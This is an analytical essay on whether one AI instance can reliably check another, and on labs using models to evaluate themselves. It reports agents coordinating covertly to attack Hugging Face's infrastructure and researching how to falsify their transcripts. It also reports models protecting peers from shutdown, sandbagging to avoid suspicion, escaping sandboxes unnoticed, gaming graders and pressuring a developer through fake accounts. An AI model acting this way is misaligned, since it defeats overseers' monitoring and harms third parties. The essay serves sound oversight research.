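Codex's Ask and Auto-review modes have the same System Authority and Authority Separation, although a person approves requests in Ask and a model approves them in Auto-review. OpenAI notes that this model is also a Codex agent, but AuthorityLens counts it as a full party, as it would a stranger from another company with separate records.

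The count does not depend on how carefully the reviewer checks requests either. If Codex's reviewer approved every request without reading it, no figure in the table of 13 configurations would change, because the agent would still need the reviewer's approval.

Like the k-user condition, AuthorityLens does not account for who wrote the evidence. Suppose the handler in bank C invents 100 complaints and writes a convincing file for each. A reviewer who reads only the files rejects 5, while one who telephones the clients rejects 90. The minimal coalition is {handler, reviewer} and the separation score is 2 in both cases, but the bank pays 95 false claims with the first reviewer and 10 with the second.

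## One AI instance approving another

A second instance of the same model, like the reviewer in Codex's Auto-review, protects the user only if it refuses bad requests that the first instance makes. It may fail to refuse them because it shares the first instance's blind spots, is lenient toward work it identifies as its own, or cooperates with the first instance to get the request through.

In the example of the 38 duplicate customer records, suppose the agent has assumed that records with the same name and birthday belong to one person, which is wrong for some of them. If a second instance makes the same assumption, it approves the deletion in good faith. If the company instead asks the first instance, in the same conversation, whether its command is safe, the instance may defend the command because it has just written it. A second instance that recognises the mistake might still approve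 the deletion to help the first one finish its task. The log would contain an approval in all three cases, but each has a different remedy.

### The chance that both reviewers miss

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The largest dataset came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second dataset, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

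Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would also tend to choose those. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the first dataset, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for these similarities. A company that buys the two best models may therefore get less variety than it expects.

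Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer itself.

An approver has only one way to be wrong about a bad request, which is to let it through. What matters is therefore how often two reviewers miss the same request. Let p be each reviewer's false-negative rate, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two always miss the same requests. Set X₁ to 1 when the first reviewer misses and to 0 otherwise, and define X₂ in the same way for the second. Both miss when X₁X₂ = 1. The covariance of X₁ and X₂ is P(both miss) − p², and it also equals ρp(1 − p), because each variable has variance p(1 − p). Therefore

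P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad requests (p = 0.1) and their errors are independent, 1% of bad requests get past both. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, 5.5% get past both. This ρ is illustrative and is not the statistic Kim and colleagues measured.

The formula can also be written as p × [p + ρ(1 − p)], where the bracketed term is the second reviewer's miss rate on bad requests that the first reviewer missed. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, that miss rate is 55%, so a second reviewer that catches 90% of bad requests overall catches only 45% of those the first reviewer missed.

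Correlation has the opposite effect on false alarms. Suppose each reviewer also wrongly blocks 10% of harmless requests, with the same correlation, and either reviewer can block a request alone.

| Correlation ρ | Bad requests that both miss | Harmless requests that at least one blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 12.25% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Two copies of an AI model that make the same mistakes interrupt users less often than two independent reviewers, so a company that judges its approvers by the number of complaints would prefer the copies.

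### Copies of one model in a card game

For copies of a current model, ρ depends on the task, and direct measurements are scarce. One comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, gave each player one of two hidden conventions for what a hint means. Language models then read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred which convention each player was using.

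Where the models had evidence about a player, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. But the chance that three copies were all wrong fell much less, from 16% for GPT-5.4-mini to 9% for Opus 5.5. If the copies of Opus 5.5 had erred independently, all three would have been wrong 0.15% of the time. When one copy misread a player, the other three sampled copies all did too 78% of the time.

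These figures put ρ at 0.75 or more for two copies of Opus 5.5 in this task, since two copies must both be wrong at least as often as three. Beaumaster and Schrater express the same result as an effective number of observers,

n = ln P(all wrong) / ln p

where p is the error rate of a single copy. Three copies of Opus 5.5 were worth 1.11 independent observers. Letting the model reason for 13 times as long made it no more accurate and left this number almost unchanged.

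When the models had no evidence about a player, most copies chose the convention that the prompt listed first. An approver that lacks the relevant facts may likewise use a default that all its copies share.

Most of the overlap in errors arose because some players were hard for every model to read. A further part was specific to each model and was largest for Opus 5.5. People also share errors because some cases are hard for everyone. In a dataset of people labelling images, three people were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, so a human second reviewer isn't fully independent either.

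Beaumaster and Schrater also examined forecasters who predicted world events. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs on different teams. Pairs who had only their training in common shared no extra errors. The organisers may not have assigned the teams at random, so the difference could have another cause. Still, the result fits the cases of Allfirst and Société Générale, where several departments relied on figures or explanations from the same trader.

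Reading hints in a card game is very different from judging a deletion request, and 0.75 may be far too high for requests with an obvious danger. The finding that should carry over is that a better model can miss fewer things when working alone without becoming a much better check on its copies.

### Leniency toward work in the same conversation

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to judge an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one experiment, the models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software project's own tests then showed which patches worked.

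The researchers varied where the patch appeared. In the fresh-context condition, it appeared in a new conversation as a user's submission. In the previous-turn condition, it appeared as the model's last reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. Discrimination in the table is the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

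| Condition | Discrimination |
|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 |
| Same turn | 0.89 |

The ratings of failing patches rose more than the ratings of working ones, which is the worst pattern for an approver.

In another test, the researchers planted comments in the code that led models to write insecure patches, then asked the same models whether to approve the patches. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch when it was presented as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

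Telling a model who had written a patch made little difference to its rating. Khullar and colleagues showed models identical insecure patches in a fresh context and said that the model itself had written them, said that another model had, or did not mention an author. The average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The bias came from the patch's position in the conversation, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

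The effect was also strongest when the model had actually written the patch. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated code by GPT-5, discrimination stayed at 0.99 even if the conversation presented the code as Claude's own. A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of other models' code may therefore measure 0.99 and then deploy a reviewer that scores only 0.89 on its own work.

Claude Code and Codex both send requests to a separate reviewer, which should avoid most of this bias. The fresh-context result is also some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the Hanabi figures. In a new conversation, a model that had written a failing patch could usually recognise that it was worse than a working one, probably because checking a patch is often easier than writing it. The tests were short and simple, though, and Khullar and colleagues did not study long sessions, in which an agent may have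 defended its plan many times before anyone reviews it.

Removing the bias doesn't guarantee a careful review. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two models review 165 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The models gave the same scores whether the authors appeared to come from famous universities, obscure ones or no named institution. But when Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers, the models found only 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to check claims against the results raised this to 22.2%. Without access to the figures, the models gave about the same average score, just over 7 out of 10, to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected and papers they had clearly accepted.

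Alharbi also had a model act as editor, reading each paper and its reviews and deciding whether to accept it. The editor matched the conference's decisions 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average model score of at least 6. Both models were older open-weight ones (anyone can download and run them), so newer models may find more errors. An explicit instruction to verify will probably remain useful even if the exact percentages change.

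### Tirole's model of collusion

Cooperation differs from both of these failures because the reviewer may see the danger and approve anyway. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) analysed this problem in human organisations. An employer (the "principal") hires a worker (the "agent") and a supervisor. The employer sees that the worker delivers parts but not how many are faulty, so the supervisor inspects a sample and reports the number of faulty ones.

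If the worker cannot reward the supervisor, the employer can simply pay the supervisor a fixed wage. The supervisor then has no reason to lie, and the employer learns as much as if they had inspected the parts themselves. But suppose the worker can offer the supervisor something that the employer does not see. Let B be the worker's gain from a favourable report, C the supervisor's expected loss from giving a false one, and t the hidden payment. Both are better off colluding if

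C < t < B

and such a payment exists whenever B > C. With a fixed wage and no risk of discovery, C is zero, so even a tiny payment is enough. In Tirole's example, the supervisor then becomes useless, and the employer would do better not to hire one.

Suppose the worker gets a $500 bonus for a clean report. Audits catch one false report in ten, and a supervisor who is caught loses $2,000, so the supervisor's expected loss, C, is $200. Both are better off if the worker pays the supervisor anything between $200 and $500 for a false report. The employer could prevent this by auditing more than a quarter of the reports, which would raise C above $500, or by cutting the bonus below $200. But a smaller bonus gives the worker less reason to make good parts, and Tirole concluded that the threat of collusion limits how strongly an organisation can reward performance.

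The payments need not be money. Tirole cited studies of French public enterprises in which foremen mostly sided with their employees, and managers struggled to learn from the foremen what was happening on the shop floor. No court would enforce such a bargain, so it depends on people expecting to deal with each other again. This is why Tirole saw a use for outside consultants and for inspectors who move between posts. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) added a bargain in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop monitoring altogether, so the supervisor does not have to falsify anything.

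### What could replace the payment between copies

Two instances of a model have no wages to share, but a payment is necessary only if the reviewer doesn't care whether the requester succeeds. Let α be the weight that the reviewer gives to the requester's gain. The reviewer is then better off approving if

t + αB > C

For two strangers, α is close to zero, so the payment t has to cover the supervisor's risk. If two instances pursue the same goal, α could be close to 1, and the condition can hold without any payment. They might not need to communicate either, because each could work out what the other would do. An auditor looking for a bribe or a secret message would find nothing. Reassigning the supervisor wouldn't help, since two instances with no shared history still have the same training.

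This is a problem only if the instances' shared goal conflicts with what the company wants. If that goal is just to keep the customer database correct, a high α gives the reviewer no reason to approve a bad deletion.

Some experiments suggest that models give weight to other models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, tested models from several developers, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All of them sometimes tried to protect another model without being given that goal, for example by deliberately making errors or disabling a shutdown process. Fortune (2026) quotes two possible explanations from the researchers, a general reluctance to harm other agents and "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The models may also be imitating the way people protect each other. Protecting a model from shutdown is more dramatic than approving its request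 for write access, so the results do not establish how large α is in an ordinary review.

Khullar and colleagues point out that self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to go easy on its own actions, resembles collusion in its effects but appears in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. A company that finds its reviewer approving a copy's bad requests therefore cannot conclude that the two are working together.

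### Unsanctioned coordination in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on difficult cybersecurity tasks with many of its usual safeguards turned off. It intended each agent to work alone, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared internal system, pooled what they learned, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure while looking for ways to pass their tests.

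METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation, and one from Redwood Research wrote the report. They had over a thousand transcripts, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

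The agents had a self-interested reason to cooperate. Many had impossible tasks and expected the same automated scorer to judge them, so a trick that fooled it for one agent would help the others. Some also offered their expertise in exchange for help, which is close to Tirole's hidden payment. But METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly because they thought the group's work would be widely useful and partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. In the terms above, they behaved as if α were well above zero.

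In one episode, an agent recognised that its next step would be an unauthorised action against a real company, and it paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no authority to approve anything. Claude Code checks the instructions an agent hands to a subagent, which addresses a related risk that one instance's words will be mistaken for a user's.

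Some agents read the messages, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner and asked the group to consent or veto, another rejected the idea. METR also found that agents developed conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, mainly to avoid disrupting each other's work. These refusals had limited effect, as more than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the message board around the start of the attack quickly joined it.

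OpenAI believes the habit of communicating spread from training in which agents were allowed to work together and benefited from it. According to the company's technical report, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during one training run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI is now training models to distrust instructions from agents without authority.

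The incident establishes that putting instances in separate environments does not guarantee that they will act as separate parties. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone there knew the source, described the instances as a single autonomous agent system working through "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". The incident does not show that a reviewer would approve a bad request out of loyalty, because these agents did not need approval to act. They were also unusually persistent. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with its production instructions and software.

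### Fresh contexts, other models, fixed checks and sampling

The main remedies work against different failures.

| Remedy | Shared blind spots | Leniency toward its own work | Cooperation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh context | Little help | Strong | Weak | The reviewer has to process the material again |
| Different developer's model | Some help | Strong | Uncertain | A second supplier, which may see private data |
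| Deterministic check | Strong where a rule exists | Strong | Strong if the agents cannot change it | Someone has to write and maintain the rule |
| Human review of a sample | Some help, and it measures the problem | Strong | Some help, usually after the action | Staff time |

A fresh context is the easiest of these to provide and should be the minimum. Developers sometimps put the review in the agent's own conversation so that the model can reuse earlier computation, but Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that the reuse is not worthwhile. A separate reviewer from the same developer can still catch many dangerous actions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran Auto-review on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Auto-review had no part in the agents' discussions, and the actions it judged were clearly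 not allowed.

Using another developer's model reduces shared blind spots only slightly. In the Hanabi study, teams of three different models misread a player together 7.5% of the time, compared with 9% for three copies of Opus 5.5. The result held both for teams of Claude models and for teams that could include GPT-5.4-mini. The mixed teams did better even though their members were less accurate on average, so variety helped, but all the models still struggled with the same players. It is also unclear how much changing developers reduces cooperation between models, since peer preservation appeared in models from several companies.

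Hugging Face used a different developer's model almost by accident. The commercial models it first tried would not analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, which kept its data in-house. This arrangement is practical for a company worried about sending customer records to a second supplier, though it needs suitable hardware and people to run the model.

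*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a design in which 21 agents propose ways to invest a fund. It warns that shared errors could turn 21 apparently different methods into "a single hidden bet", and recommends mixing models from different developers and combining them with ordinary optimisation programs. The programs help because their results do not depend on a language model's judgment.

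The joint-miss formula shows how crude such a check can be and still be worth having. An independent check with miss rate q lets through pq of the bad requests when it follows a model reviewer with miss rate p. It beats a second copy of that reviewer if

q < p + ρ(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, a program that misses half of all bad requests is a better second reviewer than a copy that misses a tenth of them. For the 38 duplicate records, a program could refuse any deletion where the two records have different email addresses or both have recent orders. It would miss many other mistakes and block the deletion of some real duplicates, such as those of a customer who had changed email address. If the agent wrote the program, the program would lose much of its independence, because the mistaken assumption about names and birthdays might end up in the rule.

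People can review a random sample of the requests that both instances approved. This catches some mistakes too late, so it suits actions that the company can reverse. But it is the only remedy here that lets the company estimate how often the arrangement fails. If a reviewer examines 300 approvals and finds no bad ones, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its approvals are bad, provided the reviewer would recognise every bad one. If the reviewer would recognise only half, the limit is about 2%. In the deletion example, the reviewer should look up the customers' orders instead of relying on the agent's list of duplicates.

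## AI laboratories whose models help test themselves

The reviewers described so far decide on a single action or code change. A laboratory that has trained a new model makes a much broader permission grant when it decides whether to release the model, with what safeguards, and how much its staff may let the model do inside the company. It bases these decisions on a large set of test results. Laboratories now use models to help produce those results, sometimes including the model being tested.

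### From test results to a release

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, released with the model in February 2026, describes how the company decided what level of safeguards and security the model needed. Three specialist teams tested versions of the model from several points in its training and reported on its dangerous abilities. Another internal team criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision.

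One threshold for the decision is whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. Anthropic had planned to use short automated tasks to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 scored too high for them to do so. The company relied instead on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job.

A release can also grant different permissions to different people. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) covers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November version. Staff use models before the public does, and Anthropic's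 August *Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate review before internal deployment.

A low score for a dangerous ability can justify weaker safeguards, and a good score for behaviour can justify wider access. A model could therefore gain more freedom by underperforming in tests of ability and appearing trustworthy in tests of behaviour. Anthropic reduces the risk from underperformance by counting the highest score that any version of the model achieved, but this doesn't help if a fault in the test lowers every version's score.

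### Opus 4.6 and its own test software

In the February card, Anthropic disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the software that tested Opus 4.6, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the system built to measure it. It did not consider this risk significant because it thought its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It also warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

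The second reason is partly circular, because a clean test result is weaker evidence if Opus 4.6 debugged the tests that would have revealed bad goals. Anthropic did not specify in this passage which tests the model had worked on. If it repaired only a coding benchmark, it could not have hidden its goals that way. The first reason doesn't depend on the tests, but it is less useful if the model's training went wrong in some new way.

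Both reasons concern deliberate tampering, but honest mistakes can also bias a result. This happened at JPMorgan, where nobody on the desk had a reason to look for an error in its favour. Suppose a set of tests has 20 bugs, ten that make the model look better than it is and ten that make it look worse. A hurried team looks into disappointing results first, so it fixes eight of the bugs that make the model look worse and two of the others. Eight of the ten remaining bugs then make the model look better than it is.

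Anthropic later corrected scores in the card that had been affected by undetected cheating. An improved cheating detector found three more cases on a set of very hard exam questions, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. On a test of web research, it flagged 11 more unintended solutions by a group of agents. Anthropic removed the leaked material and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight of the 11. The corrections were tiny, but they concerned questions with definite answers, where cheating is easier to identify than in a test of behaviour.

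Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 a few days after the model's release. The report claimed that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. This argument becomes weaker as models become more reliable. In an outside review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, METR found several of the supporting claims weak and recommended a closer look at whether the model recognised when it was being tested.

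The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would continue sabotaging safety research when the sabotage was already under way. Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, the later Claude Mythos Preview 7%, and Opus 4.7 never. A model that continues sabotage in this test might never start any itself. AISI urged caution about the results because models are getting better at recognising tests.

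### Claude as grader and investigator

According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a reference page on the model, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to grade proofs and review transcripts when it tested Mythos Preview, another Claude model. The August risk report has a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment, and so comments on the case for trusting Claude.

Much of the reason is the number of transcripts to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), for example, covers four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first used an agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which the company discovered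 in August while collecting material for METR. That set contained the fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At two minutes each, reviewing the flagged transcripts would have taken a person about 150 working years.

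Claude found all four known incidents, but this is only modest evidence that it found every serious incident. A reviewer that recognised 60% of serious incidents would still find all four about one time in eight. These four may also have been easier to find than most, since Anthropic had already found them.

The January incident also limits how far readers can rely on the February card, because Anthropic made its decision without knowing about the incident. The incident does not refute Anthropic's statement that it had found no evidence of dangerous goals, since the model's instructions had described the systems as simulated. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents disclosed since the February card, and released the new model.

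### Three influences on a test result

Suppose a laboratory tests whether its model deletes customer records without permission. It gives the model a fake company database and a program that counts unauthorized deletions. The model could lower the count by editing the program. It could notice the implausible customer names, guess that it is in a test and take more care than usual. Or it may leave the records alone only because its training taught it to do whatever graders approve of, and it expects a grader to object.

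| Influence | Effect on the count | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the test machinery | The count is false | Keep a second log that the model cannot change |
| Suspecting a test | The count is correct but too low for real work | Compare behaviour with and without the suspicion |
| Pleasing the grader | The count holds only while the model expects a grader to object | Change what the model believes about the grader |

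### Tampering and other cheating

The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to fool their automated scorer and also researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts. METR found that they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. In another case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage.

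Rein (2026) concludes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that evaluators should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted input and protect the systems that record and display them. Rein adds that current models still seem fairly bad at concealment and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence.

Agents more often cheat in mundane ways. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

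| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

An average cheating rate can hide a pattern that matters when deciding what a model may do. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company could safely use the first model by keeping it away from the kind of task where it cheats.

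The rates also include both deliberate cheating and carelessness. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent may have known this was wrong, or it may never have checked who needed the file.

Asking a model about its behaviour does not settle whether it meant to cheat. The Decoder reports that in AISI's cheating tests, models called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases and often described it as permitted. A model's written reasoning is sometimes more revealing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. The model had obtained the correct answers without authorization and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because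 a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Such a transcript is better evidence of intent than any cheating rate, but it covers only one run.

### Suspicion of a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The study also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

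Evaluators often look for such suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but future reasoning may contain less of it. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best of the tested models. Newer models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when researchers asked them to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

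AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs across all sandboxes. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there (0.36 × 0.45). The escape rates measure the model's ability to escape, because the researchers had told it to try.

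Anthropic has measured models' suspicion of being tested more directly, by examining their internal state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge scored transcripts of automated behaviour tests for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice. The judge found strong signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

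cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. A simple model shows why this matters. Let m be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it suspects nothing, and s the share of test cases in which suspicion makes it behave well. The test then measures

(1 − s)m

If the model never suspects a test in real use, the true rate is about 1.75 times the measured rate when s is 43%, and 20 times when s is 95%. But suspicion may change a choice without improving the model's behaviour, so the 43% figure cannot simply be used as the value of s.

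To estimate how much test awareness affects a model's results, Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of it in Opus 4.6. The model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions, and its other results changed little. This suggests that test awareness made Opus 4.6 look only slightly safer than it is, although the suppression may have missed some of that awareness.

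Without such a comparison, experts can disagree about the same scores. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a cybersecurity test in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts, posing as supporters, to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test.

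### Pleasing the grader

A model that does what its developer wants behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as developer and grader agree. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two motives by changing what a model believed about each side's preferences. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. The researchers used documents because a model told the preferences in a prompt might recognise a test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted.

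Both copies were then given a coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The researchers compared early and late versions from the training of OpenAI's o3.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
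|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the documents about finishing did not teach it to lie. It became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though it also believed OpenAI's leadership did not.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or the law, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The increase was weaker and less certain in some tests. Training a model to cheat also made it more sensitive to the grader, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points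 in one open-weight model and from 2 to 15 in another.

These o3 versions had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model OpenAI released. The method also cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect another goal, such as avoiding further training. This distinction may matter less for a permission grant than it seems, because either model could behave well under a monitor, which Højmark and colleagues count as a kind of grader, and differently once it believed nobody was checking.

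### Human samples and other models

CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards agency NIST, built an AI tool to search its old test transcripts for cheating by agents. People confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, but CAISI acknowledged that the tool might have missed others. Reviewing flagged cases removes false alarms, but people also have to read unflagged transcripts to find what the tool missed.

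Random sampling works for checking common problems, such as a cheating rate of 8%, but not for finding rare ones. If the first three incidents in Anthropic's 141,000 transcripts each appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 would have contained at least one of them only about 20% of the time. Evaluators looking for rare incidents have to search where those incidents are most likely.

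Another remedy is to build or grade tests with a different model. The tested model then has no opportunity to edit the tests or the grading, but the two models can share blind spots, and the tested model may still recognise the test or tailor its answers to the grader. Using tests from an outside organisation also prevents the developer from choosing the questions. Gray Swan's researchers write their own tests and keep the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but others cannot easily check whether the questions are fair.

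### Who pays, who chooses and who supplies the data

After Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.6 had debugged its own tests, the forecaster Peter Wildeford called for independent evaluators "with real authority" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). He credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail but did not think transparency could replace oversight.

METR's work shows how much an outside evaluator can depend on the developer even when neither pays the other. METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, and that assessment had limits similar to those of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

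| METR's review | Payment | Who supplied the evidence | What the developer controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | None | Mainly Anthropic, through 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview; METR also ran a few tests over ten business days | Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off |
| Hugging Face incident | None, but METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits | OpenAI, mostly during six days at its offices | OpenAI set the dates in scope and could remove information |

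METR disclosed these conditions and still challenged OpenAI. When it pointed out gaps in the Hugging Face data, OpenAI invited METR's investigators back and gave them a fuller set, but it was up to OpenAI whether to do so. In its summary on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) referred readers to a later assessment of Anthropic for which it had much more internal information, which suggests how much an evaluator's view can depend on access.

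From 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. When reviews are voluntary, a developer can stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, and a legal requirement protects against this. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client. A state agency could collect fees from developers and assign the auditors itself, though it would need staff who can judge the auditors' work.

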